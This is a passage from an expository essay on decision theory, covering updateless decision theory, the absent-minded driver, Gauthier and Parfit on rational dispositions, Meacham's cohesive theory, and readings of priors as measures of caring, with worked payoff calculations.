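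| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

A causal theorist who could choose a whole plan would never bet on "right". The first and third plans include that bet, and whatever the predictor expected, the first is $50 worse than the fourth and the third is $50 worse than the second. But when the time comes to bet, the theorist is almost certain that the predictor was right, and so should bet on "right". Schwarz accepts this mismatch. He would take one box, bet on "right" and expect $125, even though he knows that the fourth plan would have paid $175. The fourth plan requires two acts at different times, and he never controls both at once.

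This defence makes the orthodox view coherent, but the puzzle barely distinguishes that view from updateless theories. An updateless agent that evaluates plans by ordinary conditional expectation would also take one box and bet on "right", because with an accurate predictor that plan gains about $125, while the fourth plan loses about $25.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's own example is harder for the orthodox view, because it involves no predictor and no change of taste. A man sits in a bar, planning his drive home. He must take the second highway exit to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he has to sleep in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

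If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He can do better by leaving the choice to chance. If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, his expected payoff is

*p*² × 1 + *p*(1 − *p*) × 4 = 4*p* − 3*p*²,

which is highest when *p* is 2/3. The plan is then worth 4/3.

Now he reaches an exit. He always knew that he would, so he seems to have learned nothing that could upset the plan. But suppose he considers where he might be. A driver who follows the plan sees the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so he should be 60% confident that this is the first. If he now chooses a new probability *q* of continuing for the rest of the drive, his expected payoff is

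0.6 × (4*q* − 3*q*²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3*q*) = 1.6 + 1.2*q* − 1.8*q*².

This is highest when *q* is 1/3. By his present reckoning, the change raises his prospects from 1.6 to 1.8. (Both figures are above 4/3 because a drive that gets past the first exit can't end in the disastrous area, and he sees two exits on every such drive.)

However, a driver who reasons like this will do so at every exit, and he can calculate in the bar that continuing with probability 1/3 throughout is worth only 1. He wouldn't stick with 1/3 either, because expecting to use it changes his beliefs about where he is and makes 1/2 look better. The only probability that still looks best when he expects to use it is 4/9. That plan is worth about 1.19, and he could see before he set out that it was inferior.

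Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but that no inconsistency follows. Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, explain the test behind this reply. The driver should decide only what to do at the exit in front of him, and take his behaviour at the other exit as given. If he expects to continue there with probability 2/3, his options are worth

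exit now: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

continue now: 0.6 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

and he has no reason to depart from his plan. No other probability passes the test. Piccione and Rubinstein discuss the same test and prove that, in any problem of this kind, the ex ante optimal plan passes it.

So the driver can update, consider only the act he controls, and still carry out the best plan. This is a considerable success for the orthodox view, but it depends on his being 60% confident that he is at the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein also find another rule for forming beliefs reasonable, which divides the probability of each complete drive equally among the exits the driver sees on it. By that rule he is two-thirds confident of being at the first exit. Continuing is then worth about 1.67 and exiting 1.33, so he would abandon the plan. Bad plans can also pass the test in other problems.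 Piccione and Rubinstein describe a person who forgets his own first move and settles into an inferior pair of choices because changing either one alone would not help. UDT 1.0 has the same problem with the two buttons.

Milano and Perea reject the reply because it splits the driver into two agents who choose separately. They argue that when he reaches an exit, he learns that he hasn't already turned off. If he updates on that and chooses one probability of continuing for both exits, the best is about 0.53. They show that, within their model, only this way of updating protects him from a set of bets that would lose him money wherever he ended up. But judged from the bar, continuing with that probability is worth about 1.28, slightly less than 4/3. Piccione and Rubinstein don't firmly resolve the paradox, though they call commitment to the ex ante optimal plan "obviously the normative rule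 of behavior".

### The limits of beliefs about where one is

The reply to the paradox relies on a *self-locating belief*, a belief about where or when in the world one is. Cooper and colleagues examine whether such beliefs could make causal decision theory agree with the best policy more generally.

Causal reasoning can sometimes favor taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor makes its forecast by simulating you, and you think you are equally likely to be the simulation or the real person. If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If you are real, taking one box costs you $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better by $499,500 on average.

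In the mugging, the same suspicion means doubting the predictor's word about the coin. If the simulated agent cares about the real one's winnings, a causal theorist should pay once the chance of being the simulation is greater than 1 in 101.

Cooper and colleagues extend the idea to predictors that run no simulation. If the predictor's response varies smoothly with the probabilities in the agent's policy, they can construct beliefs that make the ex ante optimal policy acceptable to a causal theorist. A policy is acceptable in this sense if an agent who expects to follow it sees nothing to gain by departing from it. One of their examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin whose choices roughly track the agent's own. In that game, a causal theorist can accept cooperating with probability 0, about 0.36 or about 0.88. The last is the best policy available, and 0.36 is the worst.

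If the response isn't smooth, the method can fail altogether. In Cooper and colleagues' counterexample, the agent has a bottle of wine. The day before, a predictor poisoned it if she forecast that the agent would drink it with any probability above zero. Drinking unpoisoned wine is worth 1, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100. The ex ante optimal policy is never to drink, because drinking with probability *p* is worth −100*p*.

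Suppose the agent expects to follow that policy. Then the wine must be safe. If the agent is the real one, it would gain 1 by drinking. If it is making the predictor's decision instead, its choice doesn't matter, since the real agent will leave the bottle alone whether or not it contains poison. Any positive credence in being the real agent therefore favours drinking, so causal decision theory rejects the best policy.

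The theorem covers every theory of self-locating belief that meets two modest conditions. First, the agent must give some credence to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and must think that choosing an act makes that copy more likely to do the same. Second, it must give no credence to situations that have no chance of arising. The result depends on a predictor who can tell a probability of zero from one in a billion. A predictor might manage that by reading the agent's program, but could not by working from past behaviour. Where such a predictor exists, a causal theorist can't rely on self-locating beliefs and needs a binding commitment not to drink.

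### Schwarz's objection

*On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2018), which grew out of Schwarz's referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, objects to the theory's advice as well as to its impossible suppositions. His examples apply equally to UDT. In one, you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She predicts who will pay with great but imperfect accuracy, and you are certain never to be in such a situation again. Functional decision theory tells you to refuse, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table", since you are already being blackmailed when you choose, and he calls the advice insane.

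An updateless agent will refuse to pay only if the blackmailer is very good at predicting who would refuse. Suppose that ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000 and that the blackmailer always approaches people who would pay. A policy of paying then costs $1. A policy of refusing has an expected cost of $1,000,000 multiplied by the chance that she mistakes a refuser for a payer, so refusing is better only if that chance is less than one in a million. If she were wrong about 1% of refusers, an updateless agent would pay. Still, Schwarz can stipulate a better predictor, and the updateless agent will then accept ruin to save $1.

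Defenders of the theory reply that its followers do better overall. Schwarz answers that this depends on how one measures success. Among people already facing the blackmailer, those who pay do far better. He agrees that purely selfish followers of functional decision theory often do better if one also counts the occasions on which nobody blackmails them. But he thinks it fairer to compare theories across a wide range of decision problems, however the agents came to face them, though he admits he can't prove this. His test starts from the agent's actual situation, as updating does, while his opponents' test averages over situations the agent might have been in, as a prior does. So neither side can use its own test to settle whether one should update.

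Schwarz adds a case in which he thinks followers of functional decision theory do worse on any sensible measure. A man is deciding whether to have children, which would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed the same theory. If the theory's followers didn't have children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. Under the theory, he should therefore have children. A defender could say that Schwarz's comparison leaves out the sons who would never have been born. When a reader raised similar objections, Schwarz replied that he saw no meaningful statistical sense in which the theory's followers did better in this case.

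Another LessWrong reader argued that a person who seems to be facing blackmail might exist only hypothetically, in somebody's reasoning, and that refusing makes this more likely. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. A defender of UDT doesn't need the reader's claim. They can accept that the agent is real and still say it should choose by the prior, but they then have to justify giving weight to situations that the agent knows are not its own.

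Schwarz suggests that someone designing an agent change what it cares about instead of how it decides. A proud man who would rather be ruined than give in to a blackmailer has good reason to refuse when the demand arrives, and a blackmailer who can predict this will leave him alone. This is Rogoff's remedy applied to a person. It doesn't cover every case. Schwarz says his agent would still take both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, but he doesn't mind because such situations practically never arise.

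### Keeping faith with a past self

Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* proposes a way for orthodox theorists to accept updateless advice without changing their view of rational choice. Everyone agrees that it can be good to bind oneself in advance, so one could make a general commitment, before any particular case comes up, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who later pays the $100 would be keeping that commitment. She could admit that paying is irrational by the standards of decision theory and pay anyway, as a person may keep a promise that has become a nuisance.

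Schmied tests the idea on a version of a case by the philosopher William MacAskill. You must take one of two transparent boxes. The Right box will cover your living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The Left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death. A predictor put the bomb there because it expected you to take Right on seeing it. If it had expected you to take Left, that box would be empty. The predictor makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. Before the prediction, a policy of taking Left looks better unless burning to death is more than a trillion trillion times as bad as cleaning up the glitter. But you can now see the bomb, so taking Left means certain death.

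Schmied thinks that a person who had made the general commitment should take Left, and finds loyalty to a commitment easier to understand than the claim that burning to death is the rational choice. The proposal also fits the orthodox account of the mugging better than UDT does. It gives a person a reason to pay if she had made the commitment before hearing about the game, even if she had never thought of predictors or coins, but not otherwise.

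Unlike Nesov's contract, a general commitment of this kind carries no penalty for breaking it. The person looking at the bomb can break her word to herself, and given what she now believes, doing so would save her life. Schmied regards it as an empirical question whether anyone could keep the commitment with so much at stake. Chrisoula Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that a rational agent can be resolute, including the argument that it may be rational not to reconsider a plan. David Gauthier thought the disposition behind an act could make the act rational, but Derek Parfit disagreed. An agent that can rewrite its own program can solve the problem more directly by removing the option of reconsidering.

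## Rational dispositions and the acts that follow from them

Gauthier wanted to explain why a self-interested person should keep her agreements. He accepted that keeping a promise can leave her worse off than breaking it, and that she may know this at the time. *Morals by Agreement* (1986) defends keeping the promise anyway, because she does better in life by being the kind of person who keeps promises. Gauthier held that an act is rational if it comes from a *disposition*, or settled tendency, that it is rational to have. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, describes Gauthier's aim as justifying voluntary compliance with moral principles from instrumental rationality alone. Defenders of UDT have a similar reason for paying $100 after tails, so an objection to Gauthier may also be an objection to them.

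### Constrained maximisation

Gauthier's test case is a Prisoner's Dilemma that two people play once. With the same payoffs as for the two identical programs, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting is better by 1 whatever the other player does, so a *straightforward maximiser* defects. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates if she expects to get more by cooperating than the 1 she would get if both defected, which here means she thinks the other player is more than 50% likely to cooperate. Otherwise she defects.

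Suppose everyone can see which kind of player everyone else is. A straightforward maximiser gets 1 from every game. A constrained maximiser gets 2 when she meets another constrained maximiser and 1 when she doesn't, so her disposition is better if she has any chance of meeting one.

Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, points out a gap in this argument. If each of two constrained maximisers will cooperate only if she expects the other to, neither yet has grounds for that expectation, and both may defect. Gauthier could instead define a constrained maximiser as someone who cooperates with other constrained maximisers, but that definition is circular. Mintoff discusses a repair by Richmond Campbell, who identifies the players by some independent property, such as being ready to return cooperation when moving second. An evidential theorist lacks this property because, once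 she has seen the other player cooperate, her own choice is no longer evidence about his, and she defects.

Real people can't read each other perfectly. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, and *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate. Let *q* be the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one takes him for her own kind, cooperates, and gets nothing. In all other meetings both players defect. The expected payoffs are then

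constrained: *r*(2*p* + 1 − *p*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*) = 1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*

straightforward: *r*(3*q* + 1 − *q*) + (1 − *r*) = 1 + 2*rq*

In the first line, *rp* is what a constrained maximiser gains from her own kind and (1 − *r*)*q* is what she loses to the others. The 2*rq* in the second line is what a straightforward maximiser gains by exploiting people like her. Constraint is the better disposition when *rp* is greater than (1 + *r*)*q*, or

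*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, the results for three populations are

| Share of constrained maximisers | Constrained | Straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 50% | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 1.70 | 1.36 |

and the two dispositions do equally well when the share is one third. Even if almost everyone is a constrained maximiser, constraint pays only when *p* is more than twice *q*.

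Sugden observes in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* that Gauthier therefore shows only that constraint is better when people are readable enough and cooperators common enough. Gauthier relies on informal speculation for the claim that actual people meet both conditions. The calculation also treats *r* as fixed while one person chooses. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) refines it to allow for accidental exploitation, but argues that it still covers only a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone is choosing a disposition, *r* depends on what they all choose. With the figures in the table, nobody has a reason to change disposition in either a population of constrained maximisers or a population of straightforward maximisers.

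### Parfit's armed robber

Even if constraint is the better disposition, Gauthier still has to show that the acts it leads to are rational. Darwall (2022) describes him as inferring from the claim that agents should accept the theory of constrained maximisation that the theory is correct. Parfit argues in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that such an inference is invalid.

In his main example, a robber orders a man to open the safe where he keeps his gold, and threatens to shoot his children one by one until he does. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. Giving up the gold might not save the family, because they could describe the robber's car, which gives the robber a motive to kill them. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane. When the robber tortures him, the man says that it is agony and begs him to go on. Threats no longer affect the man, so the robber can only flee.

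Taking the drug was rational on any plausible theory, and it would be irrational to take an antidote while the robber is still in the house. But what the man does under the influence of the drug is irrational. Parfit calls this *rational irrationality*. The inference he rejects runs as follows:

1. It is rational for someone to cause himself to have a certain motive.
2. It would be irrational for him to cause himself to lose it.
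3. Therefore it cannot be irrational for him to act on it.

The first two statements are true of the man with the drug, and the third is false.

Gauthier replied that the mad behaviour was rational on any view, because it usefully convinced the robber that threats were pointless. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, changes the story to answer this reply. The robber now sees the man take the drug and knows what it does, so nothing the man does afterwards makes any difference to the robber. The man burns his own manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier's view implies that even this is rational, because it comes from a state that was worth being in.

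Promises make a better case for Gauthier. Parfit imagines that his car breaks down in a desert. The only other driver will take him home if he promises a large reward, which he can't pay until they arrive. He can't lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. The driver can see that he won't pay and leaves him behind. Parfit agrees that he would have been better off if he were trustworthy, but the self-interest theory implies that a trustworthy man acts irrationally when he pays after getting home. An updateless agent would pay, as it would in the mugging, so the driver would take it home.

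Parfit uses an example about threats to show that a useful disposition can lead to a disastrous act. Two people who can't deceive each other live on a desert island. One has a bomb and makes the other his slave by threatening to blow them both up. The slave turns himself into someone who ignores all threats, and makes himself believe that ignoring them is rational. Threatening him is now pointless, and he is free. But one day the other man forgets this and threatens to set off the bomb unless he gets a coconut. The former slave refuses, knowing that the threat is serious, and they both die. Parfit thinks the former slave was rational to acquire the disposition but irrational to refuse.

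Gauthier first accepted that refusing was rational, then revised his view. Parfit distinguishes three versions. On the first, it is rational to act on a disposition if, when acquiring it, one reasonably expected it to make one's life go better. On the second, one must also still have reason to believe that it has made one's life go better. The former slave loses that reason when he faces the fatal threat, so he may hand over the coconut. But if ignoring an earlier order had saved his life, acquiring the disposition was good for him overall, and the second version implies that he should refuse to hand over the coconut even though he will be killed.

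The third version requires the disposition to be beneficial at the time of acting. It gives the answer Parfit wants about the coconut, but no longer supports Gauthier's conclusion about promises. Being trustworthy helps a person while she is negotiating an agreement, but when the time comes to keep it, she may do better to lose the disposition just long enough to break her word in secret.

### Whether a policy requires its acts

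Gauthier developed another argument in his writing about nuclear deterrence. A country may be safer if it intends to retaliate against an attack, even though retaliating would be pointless and suicidal. The philosopher David Lewis held that the intention could be rational and the retaliation irrational. Gauthier answered that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires.

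Parfit sides with Lewis. Only the intention deters an attacker, so the policy requires the intention but not the act, which is an unwelcome side effect if it follows.

A defender of UDT can object that this separation is impossible when a predictor reads the agent's program. The predictor forecasts the act itself, so an agent that would not carry out the plan doesn't get the benefit of having it. This is a good objection to someone who hopes to intend one thing and do another, but Parfit doesn't need to assume that the agent can do this. He holds that an act may be irrational even if the agent's dispositions made every other act causally impossible. In his sense of "could", a person could have acted otherwise if only his own desires or dispositions stopped him.

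Parfit also reports Shelly Kagan's objection to Gauthier's starting point, the ordinary self-interest theory. Gauthier had argued that people would be better off believing his theory, so the self-interest theory recommends believing it. But if the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false, because the two conflict, and if the self-interest theory is false, its recommendation is no evidence for anything. Parfit adds that a demon might reward people for believing that only men called Bertie in pink bow ties act rationally, and this belief would still be false even though people benefited from holding it. Similarly, an updating agent's wish to become updateless would not by itself show that UDT is the correct theory of rational choice.

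### Meacham's cohesive theory

In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), Meacham gives advice much like UDT's without appealing to dispositions. The paper starts from a defence of orthodox theory by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who argued in 2004 that a theory isn't at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves.

One of their cases involves no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half as big as the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. The first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the second 1/4, and so on. If she takes infinitely many, God expels her from Eden, which is worth −10 to her. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking any given piece adds to her total, because one more piece can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite number. She therefore takes them all and ends up with 1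 − 10 = −9. If she could have bound herself to stop after ten pieces, she would have ended up with almost 1.

Meacham replies that an Eve who can bind herself faces a different problem, and that her success doesn't excuse a theory's bad advice to an Eve who can't. Omniscience would help her too, but a theory still has to advise people who lack it. The bad advice would be excusable if no rule could have saved an Eve who can't bind herself, but the rule of doing whatever she would have bound herself to do can save her.

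Meacham calls this *cohesive decision theory*. A *comprehensive strategy* S assigns an act to every decision problem, where a problem consists of the agent's current probabilities, its utilities and the acts open to it. The value of S is

CoEU(S) = Σ_w *ic*(*w* : S) × *iu*(*w*),

where *w* runs over the possible worlds, *iu* is the agent's initial utility function, and *ic*(*w* : S) is the initial probability of *w* on the supposition that the agent follows S. The agent does what the strategy with the highest value prescribes for its present problem. What it has learned still affects its act, because its current probabilities are part of the problem. They don't affect which strategy counts as best.

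If the supposition is an ordinary conditional probability, the theory pays in the counterfactual mugging. It is very close to UDT 1.1, but differs in several respects:

| | Cohesive decision theory | UDT 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent selects | An act for each set of probabilities, utilities and options | An output for each input |
| Source of the prior | The agent's initial probabilities | The designer's weights on world programs |
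| Utilities | Initial ones, or current ones in a variant | Fixed, over execution histories |
| Effect of the choice | Causal in one version, evidential in another | Logical, wherever a program gives the same output |
| Other agents | A "global" extension gives each a strategy | Copies of the program share one mapping |

For an agent that remembers everything, the first difference seldom matters, because different observations usually leave it with different probabilities. The second is more serious, because a person's first beliefs, perhaps as a baby, seem an arbitrary standard for the rest of her life. Meacham prefers the probabilities that a person ought to have if she had no evidence. Neither theory explains how to treat a possibility to which the prior gave no probability.

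The fourth difference affects what the agent does. According to Meacham, only the evidential form of cohesive decision theory recommends taking one box in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. UDT's appeal to logical consequences is meant to avoid having to choose between the forms, but it requires reasoning from impossible suppositions, which is also a problem for functional decision theory.

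Both theories can give awkward advice. Suppose a woman with a drinking problem enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but expects to drink if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and stay sober, so cohesive theory advises her to go, even though she doubts that she will stay sober. UDT 1.1 gives the same advice if it treats staying sober as part of a policy she can adopt. UDT 1.0 would advise her to stay at home, because it predicts her later behaviour instead of choosing it.

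### Judging acts, dispositions and plans

The burnt manuscripts are a strong objection to Gauthier but a weak one to Meacham or UDT. For Gauthier, if a disposition is rational, so is every act that comes from it, however useless. A theory that evaluates plans can compare taking the drug and burning the manuscripts with taking the drug and leaving them alone, and the second plan is better. If the drug makes that plan impossible, the burning is a drawback of the best plan the man can follow and need not count as a rational choice.

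The coconut case is a problem for both. Suppose that freedom is worth 100, slavery 1 and death 0. Ignoring threats is then a better policy in advance than giving in, as long as the chance of a fatal lapse is below 99%. A plan that made an exception for absent-minded threats would be better still, if the other man couldn't exploit it by pretending to forget. Gauthier thought any such exception might make the disposition less valuable. If he is right, a theory that evaluates plans recommends dying rather than giving up the coconut, and Parfit's objection applies to it in full.

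Meacham tests decision theories by asking whether each would recommend itself. He takes the test from the philosopher Brian Skyrms and restricts it to agents that expect to update properly, keep the same utilities and follow the theory. Evidential theory fails with the transparent boxes, where it favours a rule of taking only one, and causal theory fails with Satan's apple. Cohesive theory does better. But the test ranks theories by the plans they produce, judged from before the evidence arrives, so it favours theories that choose plans in that way. Parfit doesn't accept that failing the test is a fault, since a theory may be *self-effacing*, meaning it recommends believing some other theory, and still be the best one. Counting winnings doesn't settle which theory is best either, because the result depends on which people one counts, as Schwarz's dispute over blackmail showed.

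Meacham relies on intuitions about cases, and regards a version of cohesive theory as justified to the extent that its advice seems right. When critics ask why an agent should do what seems reasonable by its initial probabilities instead of its current ones, Meacham answers that they are assuming the orthodox standard of what is reasonable. They are, but anyone who appeals to the initial probabilities assumes the rival standard. Intuitions about cases don't consistently favour either side, since many people would admire the passenger for paying the driver when he gets home, but few would admire the man who dies for a coconut.

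Gauthier once suggested that "rationality" was a technical term in the debate. Parfit replied that he had been asking what it is rational to do in the ordinary sense, and that a stipulated meaning would make Gauthier's view trivial. They agree about which dispositions to acquire, so for someone who can no longer change his disposition, they disagree only about how to describe what he does. But the dispute has practical consequences for someone who hears the threat and can still decide whether to hand over the coconut.

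## Probability as a measure of caring

An updateless agent that has seen the coin land tails still gives the heads world a weight of one half when deciding whether to pay. Some defenders of UDT interpret the prior as a measure of how much the agent cares about what happens in each possible world, rather than as a belief about how the coin landed, which would be mistaken. On this reading, seeing tails gives the agent no reason to care less about the heads world.

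### Four readings of a prior

Dai put forward this reading in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009). He compares four accounts of the weights that a prior assigns to possible worlds, meaning complete histories of a universe:

1. Only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is.
2. All possible worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one the agent is in.
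3. Worlds are real to different degrees, and the weights measure how real each one is.
4. All possible worlds are real, and the weights measure how much the agent cares about each one.

Dai's main complaint about all four readings is that the weights look arbitrary. A prior held before any observation ought to express total ignorance, but any particular set of weights contains information. One popular choice treats the world as the output of a computer program and gives shorter programs more weight. But a program's length depends on the programming language, and the agent has no observations to base a choice of language on. Dai leaned towards the fourth reading because it tolerates arbitrariness best. People may be entitled to arbitrary values, even though arbitrariness looks like a defect in a belief.

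Caring about a world in this sense is different from hoping that it is the actual one. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher who holds the same view, gives the example in *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs* of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Garrabrant cares nine times as much about the futures with heads as about those with tails, and so would rather have a dollar if the coin lands heads than if it lands tails, but this preference doesn't imply wanting the coin to land heads.

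### Why only the product matters

The ex ante value of a policy π is

Σ_w P(w) × U(w, π),

where P(w) is the weight of world *w* and U(w, π) is the utility of what happens there under the policy. Each weight appears only as a multiplier of that world's utilities. If we halve a world's probability and double all its utilities, every term in the sum stays the same.

In the mugging, we can cut the weight on heads from 1/2 to 1/4 and let each dollar count double there:

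| Policy | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950 | ¼ × 20,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

The new weights add up to 3/4. Dividing them by 3/4 turns them into probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 and raises the value of paying to 6,600. But it multiplies the value of every policy by 4/3, so it can't change which policy is best.

The walker with the barometer does update, and her choices don't reveal the split either. Suppose her prior probability of rain is 25% instead of 40%, but whatever happens to her in the rain matters twice as much. After a low reading she thinks rain is 60% likely instead of 75%, and she still takes the umbrella. After a high reading she still leaves it. A bet on rain wouldn't expose the difference, because her winnings would also count double in the rain. After a low reading, she would accept the same odds as someone who thought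 rain was 75% likely.

However, the low barometer reading raises her probability from 25% to 60% and leaves her utilities unchanged, so we can tell which factor is the belief. An updateless agent doesn't change its weights when it makes an observation, so nothing in the way it chooses shows whether they are beliefs or values.

Dai had raised the underlying problem on a mailing list in 2003. He wrote that infinitely many pairs of probabilities and utilities lead to the same choices, so there is no objective way to divide a person's preferences into beliefs and values. Yudkowsky (2003), in *Constructing volition*, replied that one could examine people's brains as well as their choices, and find out which parts produce estimates of likelihood and which produce liking. That is a good answer for people if their brains do the two jobs separately, but it helps less with an agent whose designer has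 simply given it a list of weights.

In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (2009), Dai credits Nesov with a more radical version of the point. Suppose all utilities are positive, and let P be the probability of an event and Q the same probability with each outcome weighted by its utility, so that Q/P is the event's expected utility. If we replace P with P + ½Q, the new ratio Q/(P + ½Q) increases with Q/P, so the agent ranks its options as before, but its "probabilities" now depend partly on what it likes.

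### Betting on something of constant value

One could try to separate the two factors by betting on something worth the same in every world. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, tries several candidates. Money doesn't work, because ten dollars won by betting on hyperinflation would buy very little. A better prize is a happy planet that appears far away, where nothing on Earth affects it. If you are indifferent between getting the planet if hyperinflation happens and getting it if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.10, then your probability of hyperinflation is 10%.

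This method works well for questions about prices and weather. But it assumes that you care equally about a distant planet whichever way things turn out, and someone who holds the caring interpretation won't grant that for worlds in general. Matolcsi finds that the method also fails for more exotic questions, such as whether we live in a simulation, because it isn't clear whether the planet should be inside or outside the simulation.

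The Sleeping Beauty puzzle shows how a value judgement can affect a probability. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget each waking. Whenever she wakes, she chooses between getting a chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting one if a random number falls below *p*. Matolcsi calculates the *p* at which she is indifferent. It is 1/3 if two forgotten chocolates are twice as good as one, and about 0.382 if eating the second adds nothing, even though she knows the same facts in both cases.

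### The payer and the refuser

Applied to the mugging, the interpretation turns a dispute about rationality into a difference in values. Let *h* be the agent's weight on the heads world and 1 − *h* its weight on the tails world. Paying is the better policy when

*h* × $10,000 > (1 − *h*) × $100,

which means that the agent needs to care about the heads world only a little more than one hundredth as much as it cares about the tails world. An agent that cares about them equally pays. An agent that cares only about the world it finds itself in sets *h* to zero and refuses. Both would agree that the coin landed tails, that the predictor is accurate and that paying costs $100 here. Neither has made an error about the facts.

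A reader of Dai's post asked about an altruist who still cares about the heads worlds after learning that he isn't in one. The reader pointed out that the altruist would still be almost certain that the coin landed tails in his own world, and asked what that probability measures. The agent has to know which situation it is in, or it couldn't look up what its policy prescribes, so the caring interpretation doesn't replace belief entirely. It separates the agent's knowledge of its situation, which changes, from the fixed weights it uses to compare policies.

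The payer's attitude is easiest to understand if all possible worlds are real, as the fourth reading assumes. Paying then resembles giving up $100 so that somebody far away can have $10,000. If only one world is real, the beneficiary doesn't exist, and a person who cares only about what really happens has no reason to pay for his sake.

### Values that refer to one's own world

The refuser cares about what happens in "my world", and which world that is depends on who is speaking and what has happened. Philosophers call such values *indexical*. In 2023 Dai listed them among the open problems for UDT, because they are not stable under reflection. Before the toss, the refuser doesn't know which world will be its own, so it gives both equal weight and would like its later self to pay. After tails, "my world" means the tails world alone, so the later self keeps the money. The earlier self therefore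 has a reason to bind the later one or rewrite its values.

The earlier self's wish is puzzling if the agent's values haven't changed, because the later self then has the same aims and knows more, so one would expect the earlier self to defer to it. The wish makes more sense if learning the result has narrowed what the agent cares about, so that the two selves want different things. On this interpretation, updating means ceasing to care about the worlds one has ruled out. A defender of updating can give a simpler explanation, which is that the agent's values stay the same but paying can no longer win it anything after the toss.

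UDT avoids the instability because its utility function rates whole histories from the outside and cannot single out the one the agent is in. Dai worries that humans do seem to have indexical values, and that the theory includes no guidance on what to do about them.

A symmetrical version of the mugging makes the refuser's position less comfortable. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, and afterwards pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other result. An agent that cares about both worlds pays and ends up $9,900 ahead, whether the coin lands heads or tails. An agent that cares only about its own world sees that its $100 would help only the other one. It refuses and ends up with nothing either way, so it does worse in the very world it cares about. It can reply that its prize depends on what it would have done after the other result, which it can no longer influence.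 (An evidential theorist might pay here, if paying after tails is good evidence that she would also have paid after heads.)

### Whether any weights will do

Another reader of *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* objected that the view makes the difference between a creationist and a rational atheist a matter of taste. If no fact settles which worlds deserve weight, why not adopt a "wishful thinking" prior and care only about worlds where everything turns out well?

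Dai answered that people don't choose their priors for comfort, just as they don't assign infinite utility to everything to make themselves happy. He asked whether the reader, given a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real, would put all his money into lottery tickets. If not, the reader already cares more about simple worlds, where lotteries work as they always have. The reader conceded that this was a good point, but it concerns what people like him care about and gives someone who would buy the tickets no reason to stop. Dai thinks there can be arguments about what to care about, though he admits they are generally much weaker than arguments about rationality.

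Garrabrant tries to recover a sense in which beliefs can be wrong by distinguishing *terminal* beliefs, which are basic, from *instrumental* beliefs, which a person holds because she thinks they follow from the basic ones. Suppose you think a coin is fair because coins usually are, and forget that somebody chose this one to make a point about unfair coins. Your belief is then mistaken by your own standards, because it doesn't follow from your basic preference for simple explanations. Most everyday criticism of beliefs therefore still makes sense, but a terminal belief can't be wrong in this way. Somebody who cares only about worlds that contain a god, and reasons correctly from there, makes no mistake on Garrabrant's account.

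A requirement that everybody favour simple worlds would rule out more. Matolcsi considers a man who says there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is in the next room. Matolcsi doesn't want to treat this as a mere preference, like preferring vanilla to chocolate. A simplicity prior gives the man's hypothesis very little weight in any ordinary programming language, because a program that puts Bigfoot there has to be longer. But the program is short in some contrived language that has Bigfoot built in. The choice of language would stop mattering with unlimited evidence, but the man has to decide whether to open the door before he has that much.

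Reflection doesn't rule out the strange priors either. It counts against weights that shift as the agent learns where it is, but an agent that cares only about worlds where its lottery ticket wins, and always will, has stable values.

### What happens to accuracy

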